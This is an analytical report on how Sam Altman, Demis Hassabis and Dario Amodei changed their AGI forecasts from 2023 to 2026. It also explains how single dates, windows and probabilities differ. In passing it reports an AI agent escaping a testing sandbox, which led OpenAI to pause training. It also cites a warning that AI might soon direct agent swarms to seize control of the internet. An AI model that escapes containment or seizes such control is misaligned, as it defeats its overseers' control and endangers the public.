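# How the AGI forecasts of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei changed from 2023 to 2026

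## What is an AGI timeline, and whose forecasts are at issue?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a broad range of mental work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will exist. These forecasts are about as old as the field. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. The forecast was wrong, and for decades afterwards timelines mostly interested academics and a few enthusiasts. Today the best-known short timelines come from people who run, or until recently ran, the companies trying to build AGI.

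This report covers the forecasts of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Between 2023 and 2026, they came to speak of human-level AI as months or a few years away. Amodei was already talking about two to three years in August 2023, so he hardly fits the common account that all three first refused to name a date and then named a near one. That account fits Altman best and Hassabis in part.

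### The three men and their posts

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He still held the post on 1 December 2026, when *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) reported on his appearance at an Amazon cloud-computing conference.

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it until the summer of 2026, most recently as chief executive. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He also continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. DeepMind's former chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now runs it as a senior vice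 president under Pichai.

The announcement came on 5 August 2026, and Google's *Featured authors* page gives both men's new titles. Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time for the big picture. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% on the news. But Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day, so we can't attribute the whole drop to Hassabis.

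Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has a doctorate in biophysics. ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) traces his career from Google Brain, a lab that Google later folded into Google DeepMind, to OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and six colleagues then left to found a company that would put safety more clearly first. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Each founder held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the voting common shares before the sale, so Amodei has a financial interest in the technology he makes forecasts about.

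### One forecast, written four ways

A careful forecaster has a probability curve in mind rather than a single date. For every future date *t*, the curve gives the probability, F(*t*), that AGI will exist by then. It never falls, and it may level off below 100% because AGI might never come. Any forecast short enough to quote is a summary of the curve, and different summaries of the same curve can look like different opinions.

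Take an invented forecaster speaking on 1 January 2027. She gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2028, 35% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2030 and 65% by the end of 2031. She spreads the other 35% thinly over all later years and "never". Here is her one belief in four forms:

| Form | How she might put it | What her listener misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | "AGI will arrive in 2029." | 2029 is her likeliest year, but she gives it only a 20% chance |
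| Window | "AGI is two to five years away." | She puts 50% on the window, 15% on an earlier date and 35% on a later one or never |
| Median | "It's as likely as not by the end of 2030." | How widely her guesses spread on either side |
| Probability by a given year | "There's a 15% chance by the end of 2028." | When she thinks it more likely than not |

A journalist who heard only one of these sentences could honestly report 2028, 2029, 2030 or a range ending in 2031. If she gave the single date this year and the median next year, she would seem to have moved her forecast back by a year without having changed her mind about anything. (Her average date would be no help: with any chance at all of "never", it has no finite value.)

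Medians and probabilities are the most informative of the four, and some people in the industry use them. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, has put a 50% chance on AGI by 2028. In interviews, executives tend to give a window, such as "two to three years", and seldom say how likely they think AGI is to arrive within it. Such a forecast is hard to score because the window could be a range the speaker is nearly certain of, or just the most likely part of a much wider one.

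### Refusals, possibilities, expectations and goals

Speakers also differ in how far they commit themselves, and some decline to give a date at all. At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason" (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen*). Someone who won't name a date may privately think three years or thirty, so a refusal shouldn't be counted as a long forecast. If that person later answers "2028", they have become willing to give a date, but their estimate may not have become shorter.

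Saying that something could happen commits the speaker to very little. The invented forecaster could truthfully say that AGI "could come as early as 2027" while giving it only a 5% chance. Amodei's warning of September 2026, at least as paraphrased in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), is also only about what could happen. He warned that in six months to a year, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, he will not strictly have been wrong. The warning may still be worth heeding, since even a small chance of something that bad is a good reason to prepare.

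An expectation is stronger, because the speaker thinks the event will probably happen. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collects several statements from early 2025. Hassabis thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Amodei was "relatively confident" that the next two or three years would bring models that gradually get better than people at almost everything. These phrases suggest a probability above one half, but it is hard to infer anything more exact. In the same weeks, Altman said OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", which is a claim about know-how and gives no date, though many readers will have inferred one.

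A company goal with a date attached resembles a forecast, but managers often set targets that they only half expect to hit. A goal is therefore decent evidence of where a company will put its money and staff, and weaker evidence of what its chief executive believes. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman declared on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had met one of its own goals, an "AI research intern". OpenAI both set this target and announced that it had reached it.

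These forecasts are partly statements of intent, because the forecasters can move the date themselves. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman also promised to reduce his company's pace, as ABC News noted. On the day of the share sale, Amodei compared Anthropic to a driver who could do 200 miles an hour and chooses to do 90.

Reports blur these distinctions partly because headlines are short and the hedge is the easiest thing to cut. In the headline of ZN.UA's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, a Ukrainian news story, Altman forecasts a breakthrough by the end of 2026, but in the summary OpenAI only "may" create an internal AGI-level system by then. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) also has a firm headline, while in its summary AGI "may" arrive in that time. Readers who see only the headline or only the summary can therefore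 confuse an expectation with a possibility. Translation can also lose a "probably". Speakers add to the confusion when they state a goal and an expectation together, as when an executive says that his company is aiming for 2028 and that he thinks it will get there.

### Where things stood in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. On the Uniform Bar Exam for American lawyers, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298.

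Most published forecasts still put AGI decades away, so anyone who named a date in the 2020s was an outlier. Many of those forecasts predated ChatGPT. In a 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts, AI researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060, and a 10% chance by 2029. That level of ability is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 31 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their median answers were a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in the autumn of 2023, the researchers' 50% date had moved from 2060 to 2047.

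### Why their dates matter

Much of what investors are buying depends on when AGI arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus and concluded that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. He put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Spending that much makes sense if the payoff comes in a few years, but may not if it takes twenty. The company also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The date matters to the public too. If Amodei is right that AGI is two or three years away, a student starting a degree should want to know. Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and an earlier date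 would leave less time to reduce that risk.

Governments have already amplified AGI forecasts. In May 2025, eighteen months after saying she did not know, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told an EU budget conference that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year" (quoted in *President of European Commission expects human level AI*). She concluded that the next EU budget must be able to respond fast. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties used a freedom of information request to find the sources of her claim (The National, 2025), which included remarks by technology executives. CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that an open letter from AI researchers named three of these executives: Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker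 Nvidia.

More than 70 scientists had signed the letter when RTÉ published *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. By November more than 200 had signed, according to *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), which argues that the Commission relies on American executives when it should be asking scientists. Shrishak and Birhane campaign on the issue, so they are not neutral. But the route from the executives' remarks to von der Leyen's speech about the EU budget is well documented, and the speech presented those remarks as something that "we expect". The speech can also be read more charitably, as reporting a general shift in expert opinion rather than making a prediction of her own.

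### Reading the record

For that reason, a transcript, essay or recording of the speaker's own words takes priority over a news story about them. Where only a translation is available, a paraphrase is safer than a quotation. For Altman's remarks to TIME in the summer of 2026, the first source to consult is *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), rather than the many retellings.

Each forecast also needs the date on which the speaker made it, because a window such as "two or three years" runs from that date. Amodei gave that window in January 2025, so his target date falls between January 2027 and January 2028. Counting from an article that reprinted the quote in June 2025 would wrongly make the target five months later.

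An AGI forecast should be reported with both its date and the capability it predicts, because definitions of AGI vary from company to company. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* compares Altman's date with the even earlier ones of "his rival AI billionaires". That comparison works only if they are all predicting the same thing. A research intern, a swarm of agents loose on the internet and a system with every human cognitive ability are different things to predict, and a forecaster can be right about when one will arrive but wrong by years about another.

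## How did Sam Altman move from giving no date to naming the end of 2026?

In February 2023 Altman would not say whether AGI was near or far off. In August 2026 he said OpenAI would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of that year, though reports differ on how sure he sounded. In between he made about a dozen public statements on timing, some about AGI, some about superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all mental work), and some about systems that can do AI research. His dates did get closer, but probably by less than the headlines suggest, because the statements refer to different milestones.

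### 2023 and 2024: dates for almost everything except AGI

In "Planning for AGI and beyond", which OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman wrote that AGI might come soon or far in the future. He already wanted it to come early, because he thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow "takeoff", the period between the first AGI and much more powerful successors.

Three months later, in May 2023, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They were describing superintelligence, which they said would be dramatically more capable than even AGI, so they must have thought an earlier AGI conceivable too. Altman was therefore already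 willing to attach years to AI in 2023, though not to call them likely, contrary to the usual story that he began by refusing to talk about dates.

In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman when humanity would build AGI. Altman said he "used to love to speculate on that question", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, but had come to think it was badly posed because people mean such different things by the term. He preferred to ask when a system would have a particular capability. He still said he expected "quite capable systems" that people in 2024 would find remarkable by the end of the decade, "possibly somewhat sooner".

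That forecast has a date, a little under six years away if the decade ends with 2029, but it would be hard to get wrong. Almost any decent progress would produce systems that look remarkable to someone in March 2024, and Altman added that people might have adjusted to them by then.

He was more specific about what AGI would have to do, and his tests were fairly demanding. For him, AGI implied a major transition in how the world works, and he pointed out that the global economy didn't feel materially different after GPT-4. He also suggested that a system that could significantly speed up scientific discovery would be a huge deal, though he doubted that this was the right definition of AGI. He ruled out anything on the scale of a singularity, and he didn't expect the first AGI to come up with a final theory of physics.

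### A few thousand days

Altman wrote in his essay "The Intelligence Age", published on 23 September 2024, that superintelligence was possible in a few thousand days. He said it might take longer, but he was confident it would happen.

"A few thousand days" has no exact meaning, but 2,000 to 5,000 days, or 5.5 to 13.7 years, is a reasonable reading. Counted from the day of the essay, 2,000 days end on 16 March 2030, 3,000 on 10 December 2032, and 5,000 on 2 June 2038. That is a range of more than eight years, and Altman added that it might take longer.

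Altman's use of days made the forecast sound close. Few people would have taken much notice if he had expressed it as "some time in the 2030s, perhaps". It also wasn't obviously shorter than his forecast from the year before, because that forecast's date, May 2033, falls inside the new range, which ends five years later.

That autumn, Garry Tan interviewed Altman for *How To Build The Future*, a series from Y Combinator (YC). Tan is president of YC, a start-up investor that Altman used to run. According to the episode description, Altman predicts that artificial superintelligence is "just a few thousand days away". The description leaves out his earlier qualifications that this was only a possibility and might take longer.

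### 2025: AGI within a presidential term

Altman first gave a likely date for AGI itself in January 2025, when he told Bloomberg that it would probably be developed during the new presidential term, which ends on 20 January 2029. Axios relays a New York Times report that he also told Donald Trump in private, shortly before the inauguration, that the industry would deliver AGI while Trump was in office.

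This was a bigger step than any in the previous two years, because he now gave a period in which he thought AGI, which he had declined to date ten months earlier, would probably arrive. In his essay "Reflections", from the same weeks, he claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which suggests that he had stopped treating the definition as an obstacle. A presidential term was a convenient window to give a listener who was about to become president, and it did not follow from any stated estimate of technical progress. Altman was talking about the whole industry, so his forecast would also be correct if a rival built AGI.

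For the rest of 2025 he talked mostly about superintelligence, and not very consistently. In a June essay, quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, he wrote that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". In another conversation with Tan, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said everyone would have "unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years, unless something went hugely wrong. The two statements are compatible, since the first system could exist long before everyone has access to one that powerful. But read alone, the essay could suggest that superintelligence was imminent, and the conversation that it might not arrive until 2045.

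In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models able to do things people can't. Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline about AI surpassing human intelligence by 2030 comes from this period. "Very surprised" suggests a high probability, perhaps 90% or more, but the capability he described is much vaguer than the one in the headline. He could have meant a system better than people at nearly everything, which would be a bold forecast, or one that can do some things people can't, which was already true of chess programs.

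In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are targets for an AI system that can carry out research projects, and neither is a date for AGI.

### AGI in the past, then in the future again

In December 2025 Altman said on the Big Technology podcast that AGI had more or less been reached already, without changing the world very much so far. He proposed moving on to defining superintelligence. *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, a digest of his views in the newsletter The AI Corner, similarly says that AGI might have already happened. It says the models beat people in almost every way but couldn't learn continuously, meaning they did not notice gaps in their knowledge and then fill them.

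The newsletter also gives a rough timeline for AI in science, with small discoveries in 2025, consistent contributions in 2026 and 2027, and major breakthroughs in 2030. Altman had expected AI-assisted discovery to arrive in 2026, and it arrived in late 2025. This timeline is more informative than the remark about AGI whooshing by if he is held to the test he gave Fridman, a significant increase in the rate of discovery. It suggests that AGI in his 2024 sense was still some way off, even though he spoke of AGI as perhaps already past.

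His next date was for superintelligence. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the world might be only a couple of years from early versions of true superintelligence, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He said he might be wrong. The prediction about data centres could come true without superintelligence, because enough copies of a merely competent system could together have more intellectual capacity than eight billion people, even if no single copy were smarter than the best human.

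Two months later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that many things people had dreamed about in science fiction "could become reality". TechRadar compared this text with the June 2025 essay and judged that the language had softened significantly. This may not have been a retreat, since a statement of company principles is an odd place for a forecast, and by the summer he sounded more confident than ever.

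On 28 July 2026 the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy released an interview with Altman on the podcast *Invest Like The Best*. According to 龙's Chinese-language account, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said AGI was very close. He found it hard to say what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model couldn't do, but said it fell short of real AGI because it couldn't keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on its own. He admitted that people keep raising the standard for AGI, and thought his colleagues in 2019 would have called the 2026 models AGI without hesitation.

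In December 2025 Altman suggested that AGI had perhaps already happened, but in July 2026 he said it was still to come. The models had improved in the meantime, so disappointing progress can't explain the change. By July he was using a stricter definition of AGI, or at least taking the missing abilities more seriously.

### The end of 2026

Heath visited OpenAI in early August and interviewed Altman for more than two hours about a week later. TIME published the article on 26 August. At the time of the interview, the end of 2026 was about four and a half months away, by far the shortest time to AGI that Altman has given.

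Reports differ on how firmly Altman made the forecast. In the headline of Ledge.ai's Japanese report, *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), Altman expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system that could be called AGI. That is much firmer than the "may" in ZN.UA's summary. Neither version gives a probability.

The statement is easier to fulfil than it sounds for two other reasons. The system only has to exist inside OpenAI, so nobody outside the company needs to use or test it. Altman would also be the one calling it AGI. If he announces on 31 December that such a system exists, outsiders will have little evidence beyond the results OpenAI chooses to publish.

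ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ* (2026), a Russian translation of the TIME article, describes the new model, Astra, that OpenAI was showing visitors when Altman made this forecast. OpenAI released it at the start of September. In one demonstration, 16 AI systems worked together on a hard mathematical problem, splitting it into parts and assembling the proof. Altman thought Astra would be the first model to really invent something new, and he called this a step towards AGI. He evidently didn't think Astra was AGI, so the system he had in mind for the end of the year would have to be a later and better one.

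According to the translation's summary, OpenAI also claimed to have covered 80% of the distance to AGI. This figure is neither a probability nor a length of time. If we take it literally and count from OpenAI's founding in December 2015, the first 80% took about ten years and eight months. At the same average pace, the last 20% would take another two years and eight months, until the spring of 2029. To finish by the end of 2026, OpenAI would have to cover the last 20% about seven times as fast as the first 80%. That isn't absurd, because AI progress has sped up a lot. But nobody has said what the 80% is a percentage of, so it adds no support for the 2026 date.

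The August date is also hard to reconcile with what he had said in July. In the podcast where he listed complex physical tasks among the things AGI still lacked, he expected robots to have their ChatGPT moment in two to three years, when ordinary people could type an instruction and watch a robot carry it out. That means the second half of 2028 at the earliest. He didn't strictly contradict himself, because a laboratory robot could do this well before a popular product does. The simpler explanation is that he expected a system that does mental work by December, and had stopped requiring it to do physical work.

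OpenAI needed good news that summer. Altman admitted to Heath that the company had made mistakes and fallen behind its competitors in two key areas, one of them pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic had overtaken it in annual revenue and private valuation, and several senior executives had left. In July, Altman had said that he was perhaps too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models. The company's problems gave him a strong reason to talk up its unreleased work. But he also knew more about that work than almost anyone else, so the motive alone doesn't justify dismissing his forecast.

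### What he had got wrong about the economy

On 23 August 2026, three days before the TIME article appeared, the podcaster David Senra released a long interview in which Altman discussed a forecast that had failed. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation, takes its title from his admission that "we overestimated how fast AI would change the world."

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, Altman expected it to upend the software industry quickly. Three years later he said he had misjudged the speed. He explained that the economy has a lot of inertia because people keep doing what they did before, buying from the same companies and wanting tools that work in familiar ways. He said everyone in the field, including himself, had been too aggressive about timelines, but he was rather glad of the slower pace because he thought it made the transition smoother.

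Altman's best example was himself. He had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and knew it could take over much of his email and to-do list, yet he kept clicking, copying and pasting as he had for 20 years. He partly blamed the products. He thought AI was at the same stage as smartphones in about 2004, when he owned a Palm Treo. Most of the technology for the iPhone already existed then, but the ideas that made people want one did not. When Senra brought up a prediction that every business would be up for grabs in 2026, Altman said he'd be somewhat more conservative about the timing.

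All of this is compatible with the forecast he gave TIME, because a company could have an AGI in its data centre while most offices were slow to adopt it. But it affects how much weight his forecasts deserve. His 2023 prediction about software is one of the few he has had to compare with what happened, and he found that he had been much too early.

Lately, though, Altman has underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would advance. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, sooner than he had expected. This surely counts as a major breakthrough, and it came more than three years before the 2030 date in The AI Corner's timeline.

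### September to December 2026

Altman began to play down the importance of AGI soon after naming a date for it. In the Fortune interview, published on 15 September, he accepted that AGI means AI that outperforms humans at most economically useful work. But he thought it pedantic to dwell on whether it had been reached, even though Brockman had just welcomed everyone to the AGI era. He also said OpenAI must be willing to pause, or to hold back its most powerful systems, until it could make a convincing case that they were safe.

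OpenAI did pause that month. It stopped training and evaluating its strongest models because an AI agent had got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing models. In August it had already announced a two-week pause in training. There were only about 20 weeks between the TIME interview and the end of the year, so pauses like these use up a noticeable part of the time available. If the date slips, Altman will be able to say, perhaps truthfully, that the company chose to delay.

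Altman kept talking about how fast AI was moving, mostly without saying when it would reach any particular point. In late October he told John Collison of the payments company Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), that start-ups' proposals to rebuild the whole stack of routers, operating systems and applications from scratch would have seemed insane two years earlier, but "now maybe soon you can". At Amazon's conference on 1 December he predicted that the acceleration in AI would continue through 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He also said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. This probably shouldn't be taken literally, because he was on stage with the head of a cloud company. Read literally, it would be a forecast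 of superintelligence soon, since the next class of models isn't usually far away.

On 30 November he and Brockman had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be. If companies did adopt such limits, a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive would also have to predict what companies and governments would allow.

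Altman's most recent remarks come from a podcast that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. (In 2024 he had told Fridman that AGI definitely didn't imply a transition on that scale.) He gave no date for the singularity on the podcast. He wasn't especially confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go.

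He also explained why he had become reluctant to look ahead. According to the Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could roughly predict 2025, but that he now couldn't confidently predict even 2029. Expecting AGI within weeks might be why he couldn't. But his reluctance is somewhat at odds with his New Delhi speech ten months earlier, in which he described what the world might look like at the end of 2028.

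### Comparing like with like

Sorting his main dated statements by what he was dating makes the changes easier to judge.

| What he was dating | When he spoke | Target date | Remaining time | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | May 2023 | By May 2033 | Up to 10 years | "Conceivable" |
| Superintelligence | September 2024 | March 2030 to June 2038 | 5.5 to 13.7 years | Possible |
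| Early superintelligence | February 2026 | By the end of 2028 | Up to 2.9 years | Possible |
| AGI | January 2025 | By January 2029 | Up to 4 years | Probable |
| AGI | December 2025 | Perhaps already past | None | Tentative |
| AGI, inside OpenAI | August 2026 | By the end of 2026 | About 4.5 months | Expected or possible, depending on the report |
| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | By March 2028 | 2.4 years | Company goal |

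Altman's forecasts of ten years and, a little over three years later, four and a half months are not directly comparable. The earlier forecast was for a possible superintelligence, while the later one was for an AGI that he may have thought likely.

Altman's outer date for superintelligence moved from May 2033 to the end of 2028, about 4.4 years earlier, over a period of 2.75 years. His timeline appears to have shortened, since the date came closer instead of moving back as time passed. However, all the statements are about what could happen, so someone whose views never changed could have made every one of them honestly. Still, he mentioned the nearer date in 2026 and not in 2023, which is some evidence that he had come to take it more seriously.

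The AGI dates are even less conclusive. The end of 2026 falls within Trump's term, so Altman may already have privately expected AGI in late 2026 when he spoke to Bloomberg in January 2025. He clearly became more precise between then and August 2026. Whether he also became more optimistic depends on what he thought in January 2025, and he never gave a median date.

His definition of AGI matters more than any of this. In 2024 he thought AGI should bring a transition that people could feel in the economy. By that standard, his discovery that the economy changes slowly ought to have pushed his date back. An unreleased system in OpenAI's data centres in December 2026 wouldn't qualify either, however capable it was. Under the standard he used with TIME, slow economic change doesn't affect the date, and a run of surprising results in mathematics brings it closer.

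## How did Demis Hassabis move from "within a decade" to two to three years?

Unlike Altman, who had at first refused to give dates, Hassabis was already giving rough ones in 2023. In May of that year he thought AGI could be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In October 2026 he put it two to three years away. The outer limit fell from ten years to three, but half of that fall is due to the three and a half years that had passed. For most of this period his best guess seems to have been around 2030, roughly the date by which DeepMind's founders hoped to reach AGI when they started the company in 2010.

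### 2023 and 2024: a twenty-year project on schedule

Hassabis gave his "within a decade" answer at the Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything festival in May 2023, about seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said AGI might be just a few years away, or might arrive within a decade, which meant by May 2033. The headline of Bove (2023), *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, included only the shorter estimate.

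Hassabis was hardly bolder in February 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI-like systems within the next decade. Someone who thought there was only a 30% chance of that could say the same. Taken literally, his outer date was now nine months later, but neither statement was precise enough to make the difference meaningful.

Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind's founders had thought of AGI as a twenty-year project in 2010 and that they were on track, which implies a date of about 2030. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford, transcribed by McDowell (2026), he recalled that British venture capitalists were confused when he pitched his plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. DeepMind's first game-playing system spent months losing 21–0 at Pong, and with the money running out, he wondered whether the company was 10 or 20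 years too early.

Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, gave a slightly earlier and more exact forecast when he told Patel in October 2023 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He had published a similar forecast on his blog in 2011, and he based it on the steady growth of computing power. So by 2023, two of DeepMind's founders had expected AGI around 2030 for more than a decade.

That may be impressive, since both men chose their dates before deep learning had its first big successes, when few researchers would have taken those dates seriously. But it may also be a little suspicious, because a founder who has told investors and staff that a project will take twenty years has some reason to keep concluding that it is on schedule.

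### 2025: three to five years, five to ten, or even odds

In January 2025, Hassabis said that AGI was a handful of years away, and also that it was three to five years away, which means between January 2028 and January 2030. He was trying to restrain expectations at the time. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, reports that he didn't believe any lab would reach AGI that year, and that he criticised people who hyped the technology for business reasons.

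Two months later he told reporters in London that the missing capabilities would emerge over the next five to ten years. Read as an AGI forecast, that means March 2030 to March 2035. The earliest date was about two years later than in his January forecast, and the latest date was about five years later. No setback in AI research between January and March explains the change.

At Google's developer conference in May 2025, an interviewer asked Hassabis and Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. In July, Hassabis told Lex Fridman there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In December he returned to an estimate of five to ten years in an Axios interview, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) cites.

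Most of these answers are consistent with a single belief held all year, that AGI was as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2030 but could come well before or after. He said this outright in July, and "just after 2030" is close to it. The March window contains the end of 2030, and the December window opens at about that point. Only the January window is too early, by less than a year. It seems much more likely that he gave different round numbers in different conversations than that he changed his mind four times in twelve months.

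### January to June 2026: closer to 2030

Hassabis gave two forecasts in one week at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he told a joint session with Amodei that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, and also put the wait at "five to 10 years". If "within the decade" meant by the end of 2030, as it had in July, half of his probability fell before the five-to-ten-year window opened. This is a good reason not to treat his windows as carefully worked-out ranges. He also said that the systems of the day were "nowhere near" AGI, which made him sound like the sceptic among the lab leaders.

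In April, Hassabis saw a very good chance of AGI within the next five years, according to 澎湃新闻's Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). That means by April 2031, only four months after the end of 2030. But "a very good chance" is surely more than 50%, so this may be the first sign that he was becoming more optimistic. The evidence would be stronger if he had given a number.

On 19 May 2026, Hassabis closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". By "singularity" he meant the new era he expects AGI to bring. The phrase got a lot of attention, but his forecast had barely changed. In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though he now thought 2029 was possible.

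His fullest answer came in a London lecture with the computer scientist Wendy Hall, probably in early June, since the speakers mentioned an upcoming conference in July. In the transcript, *The Future of AI* (Hassabis, 2026), he said he expected AGI in around four or five years, "so around 2030". He later put the chance at 50% for 2030, with some margin of error, and added that the timeline could be shorter if recursive self-improvement worked and longer if it didn't.

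In July 2025, January 2026 and June 2026, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by about 2030 at 50%. Eleven months had passed without AGI, so his estimate should have fallen slightly if he had learned nothing else. If he had originally put a 5% chance on AGI arriving in those months, the 50% should have become (50 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 47%. Staying at 50% therefore implies that he became slightly more optimistic, though the change is too small to distinguish from rounding.

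### What he said at Stanford

Reports differ on the forecast Hassabis gave at Stanford's business school. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as expecting AGI in "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". 澎湃新闻 reported that he narrowed his window to three to five years, with an error of no more than one year.

The school's own transcript supports 2030. The software that produced it rendered the date as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", but Hassabis had just said that AGI was only a few years away, so he can't have meant twenty or thirty years. In the other version, somebody seems to have converted the date into a waiting time and left "plus or minus a year" attached. The conversion is reasonable, since the period from 2029 to 2031 runs from about two years and seven months to about five years and seven months after the talk.

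The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) dates the talk to Friday 22 May, three days after the "foothills" speech, though the school did not publish the transcript until 18 June. Hassabis therefore gave "2030, give or take a year" before the London lecture. In that lecture he gave AGI only even odds by 2030, which leaves a good deal of room for later dates and suggests that "give or take a year" did not mean he was nearly sure of 2029 to 2031.

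### July to October 2026: the first clear change

In July Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for an American-led body to oversee advanced AI. In it he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". "Probably" makes this an expectation, but "a few short years" could mean three or five, so the essay doesn't show whether he still had 2030 in mind.

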